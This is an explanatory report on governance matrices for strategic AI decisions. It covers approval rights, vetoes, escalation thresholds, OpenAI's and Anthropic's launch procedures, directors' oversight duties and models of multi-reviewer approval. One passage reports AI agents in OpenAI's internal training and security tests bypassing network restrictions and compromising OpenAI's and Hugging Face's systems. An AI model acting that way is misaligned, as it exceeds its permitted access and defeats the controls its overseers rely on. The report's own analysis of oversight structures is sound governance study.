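# Governance matrices for strategic AI decisions: who approves building models, releasing weights, selling datasets and entering regulated markets

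## What a governance matrix is and which AI decisions it covers

A governance matrix is a table that shows which roles or bodies in an organisation have rights over each kind of decision, and the thresholds at which a decision moves to a higher level. Companies have long used such tables for contracts, hiring and capital spending. AI developers, and companies that buy or adapt AI, can use them for larger choices, such as whether to build or publish a model.

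Each row of the table is one kind of decision, and each column is a role. The roles usually run from the product team that wants something done, through technical and legal reviewers, to the chief executive, a committee of the board and the full board. Each cell shows whether that role can propose, review, approve, veto or reverse the decision. A veto blocks a decision before it takes effect, while a reversal undoes or changes a decision that someone else has already made. An approval threshold is the amount, risk level, capability or legal trigger above which a higher body must approve a decision. Passing the decision up is called escalation, which also happens when reviewers disagree.

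An invented row, for a company that licenses data to outside buyers, might look like this:

| Decision | Product team | Technical and legal reviewers | Chief executive | Board committee | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License a dataset to an outside buyer | Proposes the deal and describes the data | Privacy counsel and security lead may each veto | Approves up to $5 million if the data describe no identifiable people; may suspend deliveries at any time | Approves above $5 million, or at any price if the data describe identifiable people; alone may lift a veto | Approves any exclusive licence |

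Under this row, the chief executive can sign a $2 million licence for weather readings. A $2 million licence for hospital scans goes to the board committee, because the patients may be identifiable. If the privacy counsel vetoes the scans deal, it can go ahead only if the committee lifts the veto. The company would normally set a gate before signature, a point at which work must stop until the reviewers have seen specified evidence and the right person has approved. Here the evidence might be a test of whether an outsider could re-identify the patients. Afterwards, the company should keep a decision record, a written account of who decided, on what evidence and over what objections.

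### Where the form comes from

The right-hand columns come from boardroom practice. A board cannot take every decision itself, so it uses delegation of authority, in which the board formally passes approval power to executives, and they pass it to managers, within stated limits. At the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, *2.6 CEO/President’s Delegation of Authority* says that the president may pass authority to senior executives and may limit or revoke it at any time. A reserved matter is a decision that the board keeps for itself. IoD Ireland's *Illustrative List of Matters Reserved for the Board* gives strategy, large sums and the company's own governance rules as typical examples.

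Boards commonly write both down in one schedule. In *Appendix 3*, a table of delegated authority on the UK government's website, the columns show the subject, what the board reserves and what falls to the chief executive. The Singapore Institute of Directors recommends a fuller "Authority Grid", which its *eGuide to CG Code* describes as a leading approach. The grid shows the type of participation and the approval limit for the chief executive, the chairman, the board committees and the full board. It has most of what a governance matrix needs, but lacks the product team and the reviewers.

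Those left-hand columns come more from project management, especially the RACI chart, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In the University of California, San Francisco's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, job titles run across the top, tasks run down the left side and each cell holds a letter. According to *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights* (Greer, Jordan and Sytch, 2026), RACI is the most common tool for dividing up decisions.

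### Why RACI is not enough

RACI's main weakness for strategic AI decisions is that it does not separate advice from veto. In a sample chart from the US health research agency AHRQ, one approver makes the decision and any number of consulted people make recommendations. A security lead who thinks a model is too dangerous to publish and a marketing manager with a view on the launch date would both be marked C, for consulted, and the approver could overrule either of them. Some variants add a letter for sign-off, but the standard four letters do not include one.

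McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that RACI leaves too many people with a vote or a veto. Both problems arise when a chart doesn't specify who can block a decision. People with standing in the company will then take that power, but a safety reviewer three levels below the chief executive probably lacks the standing to do so.

Users also disagree about what the letters mean. In UCSF's version the responsible person does the work, and in AHRQ's that person researches the options. Greer and colleagues use the term for two to four people who debate the choice with the decider. They asked 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years which role had the final say. Half named the accountable person and half the responsible one. A workshop poll at one firm is weak evidence of how common the confusion is, but Greer and colleagues report latent disagreement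 at nearly every organisation they have worked with. They blame misuse rather than the tool, and advise teams to write a plain description of each role. That would clear up the confusion over letters but would not supply the missing right to block.

RAPID, a scheme from the consultancy Bain & Company, does supply it. People with an "input" role may advise but not veto, while people who must "agree" have to sign off before a proposal can proceed; executives with legal or regulatory duties are the standard example. Bain's *Who has the "D"?* adds that only a few people should hold this power, and that anyone who uses it must offer an alternative or escalate to the person who decides. If the decider on an AI launch is a chief executive who wants it to go ahead, escalation sends the objection back to the person it should restrain. A matrix therefore has to name who may lift a veto; the invented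 row gives that right only to the board committee.

McKinsey proposes a different replacement, DARE (deciders, advisors, recommenders and execution stakeholders), in which advisors cannot delay a decision by demanding more data or analysis. That may suit a routine product choice, but it is a poor fit for publishing a powerful model, because a safety reviewer often needs to demand more testing.

Another solution is to have separate bodies for advice and approval. The drug maker AstraZeneca has an AI Resolution Board that reviews and approves high-risk uses of AI, and a separate consultancy service that gives project teams informal ethical guidance (Spink and Davis, 2025, *Designing AI Governance Structures*). An impressive title changes little if a body lacks the power to approve, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a council that "can recommend but not decide"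 a committee.

### Four decisions with different risks

A company may build a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell hosted access, which it can monitor and withdraw. It can also publish the weights for download, but it cannot undo such a weight release. Companies also sell or license datasets, often to firms that train models on them. A company may also take an AI product into a regulated market, such as medicine, banking or defence, where the product or its seller needs permission or must meet special legal duties.

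| Decision | Cost | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the harm | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a foundation model | Enormous for a leading developer; far lower for a company that adapts an existing model | Partly: it can stop training or shelve the model, but the money is gone | Investors first; outsiders too, if the model acts outside its test environment or a thief copies it | EU AI Act and California's SB-53, for the most capable models |
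| Releasing model weights | Close to nothing once the model exists | No | Mostly strangers whom users of the model harm | The same laws on models |
| Selling or licensing a dataset | Small; the deal brings money in | Partly: it can end deliveries and demand deletion, but cannot trace every copy | People whom the data describe, and authors of the material | Privacy, copyright and contract law |
| Entering a regulated market | Moderate to high: testing, licences, specialist staff | Partly: it can withdraw, though duties to existing customers may continue | Patients, borrowers and others who depend on the product | The rules of the sector, often with permission before the first sale |

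The AI developer Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives some idea of what building models costs. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Those sums also pay for serving customers, so they overstate the cost of any one model. Even so, spending on this scale would reach the board without a special rule.

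A decision's cost is a worse guide to who it might harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of a separate company, Hugging Face. Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI before release. Under SB-53, large developers must publish how they manage risk even for models they use only internally, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own published rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

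People outside the company can bear much of the harm from the decisions in all four rows, but the matrix has no column for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports the same gap in its own RACI chart for AI controls. In that chart, the layer outside the organisation is not accountable for or consulted on anything, although every record is ultimately meant for it.

### Why a spending limit is not enough

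Governance matrices traditionally use monetary limits to determine who can approve a decision. In a schedule from the British Post Office (2025), released by a public inquiry, the board could approve product launches and sales tenders of up to £10 million each. Such limits work well enough when more expensive decisions are also riskier.

Under a pure spending limit, a product manager could approve the release of model weights, because a developer that has already paid for training can publish them for the price of some storage and an afternoon's work. No higher body could reverse the release afterwards. A spending limit also misses dataset deals, because they bring money in. A limit on sales would catch a large contract for weather readings but miss a cheap one for medical records.

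Companies therefore need thresholds based on something other than price. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or higher-level approval. A company can also set the threshold by residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For ordinary companies, Spink and Davis suggest triggers such as possible serious harm to customers, sensitive data or the automation of significant decisions.

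Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Nobody can reverse a weight release, so its reversal right in the matrix stays empty and control depends entirely on the veto and the gate. They also point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Someone has already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If a company's only gate is at release, its reviewers must judge evidence shaped by those earlier choices when commercial pressure is highest.

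### What outsiders can know

Most governance matrices are internal documents, but listed companies do publish the top layer, which sets out the responsibilities of the board, its committees and the chief executive. White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) reproduces Provision 14 of the UK code, which says companies should put these responsibilities in writing and make them public, or explain why they have not. The regulator's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (FRC, 2024) advises keeping a formal schedule of reserved matters so that everyone knows who is responsible for a decision. These documents rarely show what the chief executive has delegated to product heads, or whether a safety reviewer can block anything.

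AI developers publish somewhat more about dangerous models, in policies called safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these against 65 criteria and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They also warn that written commitments may not match what a company does.

A share prospectus is stronger evidence, because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October, and within two days readers had reached different conclusions from it about who holds power. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) stresses that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, may elect a majority of the board, and calls this substantial power. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both may be right, since the trust could have the power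 to elect directors while others have the power to overrule it. In Sharma's view, the filing leaves open how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and whether the arrangement would survive the cost of a delay.

Court records, public inquiries and settlements with regulators can expose internal rules in more detail. They mostly concern companies where something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to normal practice.

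Surveys cover more organisations, but they tend to record whether a committee exists rather than what it has the power to decide. Spink and Davis collect three. In a 2024 Gartner survey, 55% of 1,808 respondents worldwide had an AI board. In a 2025 survey by the privacy association IAPP, 39% of 670 had an AI governance committee. In a 2025 Australian index, 33% of 418 had an AI risk or governance committee, rising to 90% among the 50 leading organisations. The questions and samples differ, so the figures do not show a decline. A respondent whose committee only gives advice could answer yes in any of these surveys. The Australian index also found that 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI systems, but only 25% had clearly designated roles for responsibility over AI.

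Ready-made templates are the easiest material to find, and most come from vendors, consultants and professional bodies. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* lists 24 possible roles and sorts AI uses by risk, from a light approval path for low-risk uses to legal input, formal testing and executive visibility for high-risk ones. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any company decides this way. Success stories need similar care. A unit of the chipmaker Intel sped up its product planning after giving one manager the final say, according to three partners at Bain & Company, which promotes the method.

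## How approval rights are divided among staff, executives and the board

OpenAI's published documents show who holds most of the rights in a governance matrix when the company launches a powerful model. The main source is Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

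### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

Appendix B does not name who may propose a launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's 2026 account of how it complies with Californian and European law, does list who may propose changes to the framework itself, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel.

Staff supply the evidence for a launch in two reports. A capabilities report covers which dangerous tasks the model can perform, and a safeguards report covers whether the protections around it work. Executives and the board therefore depend on what these staff choose to test. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its preparedness team as the staff who identify and measure dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much of that team is left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team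 in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to launch, according to OpenAI's announcement of the updated framework. It can also ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The group approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system might cause severe harm, but it can only advise on launches. OpenAI's leadership appoints members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

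The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk. The person who answers for the company's revenue therefore also decides how much danger outsiders should bear. Appendix B does not limit which of these decisions the chief executive may delegate.

The board acts last and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, but Appendix B gives nobody a veto and does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee before a launch. The board can reverse the launch of a hosted model, although some of the harm may already have happened.

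### What the California memorandum added

The committee's position looks much stronger in a document from October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board. It may require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so the parties were confirming a power they believed it already held, although Appendix B omits this power.

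The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The company and the foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in these areas. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

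How active OpenAI's safety committee must be depends on the contract. A launch has to wait for the committee if its approval is required, but if the committee can only halt launches, a model goes out unless the committee learns of a problem and intervenes in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". The best clue is court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who mentioned requests for data "prior to final review" that delayed models. This suggests that the committee examines at least some models before launch.

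The committee also needs some independence from the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a further condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Many of the other directors still sit on both boards. They may find it hard to set aside the company's growth when deciding whether to delay its main product, whatever the charter requires.

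European rules also involve the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its directors oversee systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale, for EU purposes. They and the foundation's committee also receive material changes to the framework. OpenAI does not list a right for the Irish directors to approve or block a launch, and it refers readers to Appendix B for launch decisions. To stop a model, the directors would have to rely on their ordinary powers as directors of a subsidiary, whose parent can normally replace them.

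### Whether the 2026 rewrite moved the final decision

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring and isolation but does not change who has the right to approve a launch.

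OpenAI has given its safety, security and research teams a new power to pause activity without asking the chief executive first. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages these teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI has since added checkpoints and given staff a right to pause, but the chief executive still seems to make the final decision. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.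 A day later, Stokel-Walker still wrote that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Anthropic and the other large developers

Anthropic gives outsiders more say than OpenAI does over who sits on the board, but it is less clear who makes the final decision on a launch. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and may appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and they helped choose the first trustees.

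The power to appoint directors works slowly. If the board approved the release of a dangerous model, the trust could replace the directors responsible, but the model would already be in use. To stop a particular release, the trust needs either a right of approval or directors who will block the release on their own initiative.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one situation in which the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy requires this if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to use that argument, so it makes sense to require approval from people who are less exposed to the competition.

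The trust has also gained better access to evidence. Since version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and has promised it regular briefings. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps external review in the risk-report process.

The 2024 version of the policy gave decisions on ordinary launches to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the 2026 prospectus to defer to the board.

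*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability as a feature that developers' policies share. The policies differ in how precisely they identify the person accountable. The table uses the February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Companies revise these policies often, so some job titles and committees may have changed since.

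| Developer | Who decides on releasing a dangerous model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate; the foundation's safety committee may halt the release | 2025 framework and California memorandum |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust as well, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | 2024 policy for the executives, version 3.0 for the board and trust |
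| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | 2025 framework |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | 2025 framework |
| Meta | A leadership team | 2025 framework |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | 2025 framework |

None of the last four frameworks names the company's board as the approver. Phrases such as "senior leadership" also leave it unclear whether each executive can block a release or whether the most senior one decides after hearing the rest.

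### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law places a company's business under the board's direction but lets the board delegate most decisions, so directors do not have to approve each launch. The board must approve a few decisions itself, such as a merger.

Directors have a duty of oversight, which comes mostly from court rulings. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information about whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they never set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignored the information it produced. Directors who consider a warning honestly and then make a bad choice are usually not liable.

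Delaware courts examine a board's oversight more closely when it involves the company's central safety risk. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the issue, and its minutes showed no discussion of the warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives, so a head of safety may have a legal duty to report serious warnings upward.

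These rulings suggest that an AI developer's board should receive regular reports on dangerous capabilities and incidents, have a way to hear bad news without relying only on the chief executive, and keep minutes of its response. These measures matter more now that California and the EU have turned parts of the safety frameworks into legal obligations, because legal compliance is at the core of the board's oversight duty. The board can still leave launch decisions to management.

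Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue them for breaching it. A board that wants to protect the public has to reserve decisions for itself voluntarily or accept terms like those in the California memorandum.

### How many approvals to require

Once a company knows who could approve a decision, it must choose how many of those people need to approve it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, any one of several reviewers can approve it, just as a founder turned down by one bank can try another.

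Reviewers make mistakes whether a project needs one approval or two. Suppose that two reviewers judge independently, and that each approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve, 81% of good projects pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 99% of good projects pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

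| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 9% |
| All of three must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The best rule depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. Suppose a company receives 100 proposals, of which 90 are good. Requiring two approvals instead of one blocks about eight more good projects and about two more bad ones. The second approval is worth requiring if the damage from a bad project is more than about four times the benefit of a good one. Requiring a third approval blocks another seven good projects and fewer than one bad one, so the damage has to be nearly 12 times the benefit.

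A new feature in a photo app needs only one approval. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might easily meet either test for requiring more, if the company counts the harm to everyone. A company that counts only its own losses will require too few approvals.

The 9% figure assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If both rely on the same test report, both will miss whatever the tests missed. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 30% of bad projects get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, 19.5% get through, more than twice the 9% expected.

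A shared boss weakens review in a similar way. Suppose the second reviewer's job depends on an executive who wants to launch, and this pressure raises the reviewer's pass rate for bad projects from 30% to 60%. Requiring both approvals then lets through 18% of bad projects. Both reviewers may also become careless because each expects the other to catch problems.

Requiring approval from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would add less protection than the table implies, because the leaders who make the final decision also appoint the group's members and decide whether to renew their terms. The foundation's safety committee is a better second reviewer because its chair does not sit on the company's board, but it still depends heavily on evidence from the company's staff. Outside testers can reduce that dependence, particularly if the company is not the only one choosing them. OpenAI's framework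 lets the advisory group seek independent expert opinions. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger because its trust can ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers.

### Formal authority and real authority

A board can hold every approval right in the matrix and still have little control over what is decided. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows little about the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough.

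In a simple version of their model, the board learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of cases and the staff do so in 80%, independently of each other. Out of 100 cases, the board has formal authority in all of them but real authority only in the 20 where it acts on its own judgement. In another 64 (0.8 × 0.8), only the staff are informed, and the board approves what they recommend. In the remaining 16, neither knows enough, and by assumption nothing goes ahead.

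The board could study each proposal more closely, but Aghion and Tirole show that it would then overrule staff more often, giving them less reason to work out good proposals. Delegation encourages initiative but reduces the board's control. In their model, delegation works better where boss and subordinate want similar things, or where a decision matters a great deal to the subordinate and little to the boss.

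Dangerous AI models fit neither condition well. A product team that earns bonuses and prestige from launches may want something different from a board whose duty is to the public, and the board has a great deal at stake. Unlike the boss in the theoretical model, an uninformed board can also refuse to approve the recommendation until it understands the evidence.

The main doubt about OpenAI's safety committee is also whether it has real authority. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation could probably fix this, because the California memorandum requires the company to lend it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

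### Central approval or delegation

The best argument for central approval is that harm from a bad launch falls on people outside the company, while the benefits go to those who proposed it. A senior body weighing that harm has less at stake in any single product. It can also apply the same standards to similar models, and stop two divisions from separately approving parts of a risk that nobody would have accepted in full.

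The best argument for delegation is that boards are slow and their attention is scarce. No board can meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to deal with a security alert. Developers also release models often, and a board that had to approve every update would soon be reading summaries and approving everything, which is the rubber stamp that Aghion and Tirole describe. It would have less attention for the one model in 20 that it should challenge.

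Both arguments can be right, because a company can reserve the right to start something dangerous for its top leaders and give many staff the right to stop it. If a mistaken pause wastes a few days of work and a mistaken launch could kill people, it makes sense to let an engineer order a pause but not a launch.

Too many people can hold the right to stop a project. If five people each held a permanent veto and made mistakes at the rates in the table, almost no bad projects would pass, but only 59% of good ones would. Managers would then look for ways around the process, perhaps by calling a launch a test. Bain's advice to give few people a veto is sound for permanent vetoes.

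A company can let more people stop an AI system temporarily than permanently. An insurer that uses AI to assess claims could let any senior engineer or claims manager suspend the system for 48 hours. The chief risk officer would then decide whether to extend the suspension. If she lifted it over a written objection, the board's risk committee would receive the objection and her reasons before its next meeting, and could switch the system off again.

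## How approval thresholds are set

A company must choose which decisions its staff, executives and board can each approve. Most companies begin with monetary limits, because anyone can check a contract's value against them. For decisions whose danger depends little on price, they can add risk tiers, capability thresholds and legal triggers, or list decisions that always go to the board.

### Limits in money

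Listed companies and public bodies publish some of their approval limits. Caledonia, an investment company, reserves for its directors any spending or liability of £45 million or more in its *Responsibilities of the Board* (2026). Its limit for borrowing outside an approved policy is £10 million, so one company may need several limits. Headlam, a flooring distributor, requires its directors to approve investments above £2 million in its *Matters Reserved for the Board*.

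Headlam's board must also approve contracts that last more than 12 months and commit the company to more than £1 million of spending or revenue. Because the rule counts revenue, it covers some sales that a spending limit would miss. For example, the board would have to approve a two-year licence for customer data at £1.5 million, but not a one-off sale of the same data at the same price, unless another rule covered it.

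Public bodies often publish the lower levels too. The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) sets these limits for purchases within an agreed budget:

| Total cost | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Below £100,000 | Staff, under the purchasing procedure |
| Up to £500,000 | A member of the executive board |
| Up to £2 million | Chief financial officer |
| Up to £5 million | Chief operating officer |
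| Up to £10 million | Vice-chancellor, normally with the executive board |
| Over £10 million | Council, the university's governing body |

AI projects often arise after an organisation has set its annual budget. Surrey sends any spending beyond a department's budget to the executive board. NHS Blood and Transplant's draft *Scheme of Delegation* for 2026/27 sets delegated authority at zero for project spending outside existing budgets, so a manager could not start even a small unbudgeted AI project on their own authority.

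Neither Caledonia nor Surrey mentions AI in its schedule. Under the money limits alone, Surrey's staff could use the ordinary purchasing procedure to buy a £90,000 AI tool that ranks job applicants.

### Limits as a share of the company's size

A company can also set a limit as a percentage of its revenue, assets or market value, so the limit grows with the business. UK company law combines a percentage with fixed sums for deals between a company and its directors. Shareholders must approve the deal if the asset is worth more than £100,000, or if it is worth more than £5,000 and more than 10% of the company's net assets. Until July 2024, the UK's listing rules also required a shareholder vote on deals equal to at least 25% of the company by any of several measures, including assets and market value. Most such deals now need only a public announcement.

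Thresholds set as a percentage of market value can work badly for AI developers, whose value may rise much faster than their directors' understanding of the technology. If a board lets management spend up to 0.5% of market value on a single project, the limit is $100 million at a valuation of $20 billion. If the valuation rises to $200 billion, management can approve a $1 billion training run, even though the board has learned nothing new about the risks.

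A threshold based on revenue may not suit a young developer, which may have very little, and one based on assets may miss computing power that the company rents. A simple solution is to add a fixed ceiling, so that the threshold is, for example, 0.5% of market value or $150 million, whichever is lower.

### Why companies leave smaller sums alone

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, 1996) explains spending limits as a way to save on audits. It models a division manager who knows more than headquarters about how productive an investment would be, and who likes to control more capital. If headquarters simply asked her how much she needed, she would exaggerate. Headquarters could audit every request, but audits cost money.

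In this solution, headquarters gives the division a spending limit and does not review anything below it. A manager who wants more has to ask, and headquarters audits some of these requests. If it audits a request, it grants the amount the investment justifies. Otherwise it grants a compromise amount. The risk of an audit discourages managers from exaggerating, so headquarters does not need to audit every request.

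This arrangement predictably leads divisions with poor prospects to invest too much, because headquarters does not find it worthwhile to check them, and divisions with excellent prospects to invest too little. Headquarters accepts both errors because they cost less than constant auditing.

That reasoning depends on small spending causing small losses, which is not a safe assumption for AI. Companies can still occasionally audit a random sample of the AI decisions that fall below their thresholds.

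John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and chief financial officers for *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (2015). Chief executives were least willing to share or delegate decisions about mergers and acquisitions. They delegated investment and other financial decisions more readily, especially in large or complex companies.

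Chief executives delegated less when they knew a lot about the project, had an MBA, had been in the job longer or received more of their pay as incentives. These are correlations from executives' own answers, and they do not show whether delegation led to better decisions. But they suggest that an expert founder with a large shareholding may be unlikely to give up launch decisions voluntarily, so a board that wants a say in them should set the threshold itself.

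### Working out where the line should be

A company can estimate when a review by a higher body is worth its cost. Let q be the fall in the chance of a bad approval that review brings, and L the loss that a bad approval would cause. Let s be the share of that loss that the company could recover by reversing the decision, and c the cost of the review. The company should escalate when:

q × L × (1 − s) > c

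Suppose a review costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a bad approval by four percentage points, so q = 0.04. If the company hosts the product, it might recover 80% of the loss by switching it off. It should then escalate the decision if the loss could exceed $25 million. If it can recover nothing, as with a weight release, the threshold falls to $5 million.

The answer also depends on the quality and speed of the review:

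| Illustrative case | q | s | c | Escalate if the loss could exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible decision | 0.04 | 0.8 | $200,000 | $25 million |
| Irreversible decision | 0.04 | 0 | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Irreversible, and the reviewer mostly repeats earlier work | 0.01 | 0 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Irreversible, and the review delays a valuable launch | 0.04 | 0 | $1.2 million | $30 million |

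In the third case, the formula seems to imply that the company should hold fewer reviews, but the company would do better to find a more independent reviewer. In the last case, the company could start the review earlier so that it no longer delays the launch.

The estimated loss, L, should include harm to people outside the company. A lender that counts only its own legal costs might put the loss from a faulty credit model at $3 million and skip the review. If the model could also cost rejected applicants $40 million, the review is easily worth having.

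Nobody can measure q precisely for a rare disaster, but precision matters less when the possible loss is huge. If a bad approval could cause $1 billion of irreversible damage, a $200,000 review pays for itself as long as it lowers the chance of that approval by more than one in 5,000.

### Risk tiers

Risk tiers group decisions by how dangerous they are, and each tier has its own approver. Surrey uses tiers alongside its money limits because, according to its scheme, a transaction's value can be a poor guide to its risk. An executive can approve low-risk partnerships, the provost (a senior academic leader) approves medium-risk ones, and the vice-chancellor approves high-risk ones. A committee on partnerships and reputation first makes a recommendation on medium- and high-risk partnerships.

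Combining risk tiers with monetary limits can create gaps or overlaps in approval authority. For consultancy work, Surrey's provost approves jobs that are high risk and worth more than £250,000, while an executive dean approves jobs that are medium risk and worth less than that. Neither row covers a high-risk job worth £100,000. For research contracts, Surrey uses "or" instead of "and", so a low-risk contract worth £300,000 matches both the dean's row and the provost's.

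The labels can also be vague. A product team that wants a quick approval has good reason to call its project medium risk. For new subsidiaries, Surrey avoids this problem by defining low risk with facts anyone can check. The subsidiary must be wholly owned, use standard governance documents, need no bank account, seek no investment and receive no staff, intellectual property or other assets from the university. The vice-chancellor can approve a subsidiary that meets every condition, and the council decides on any other.

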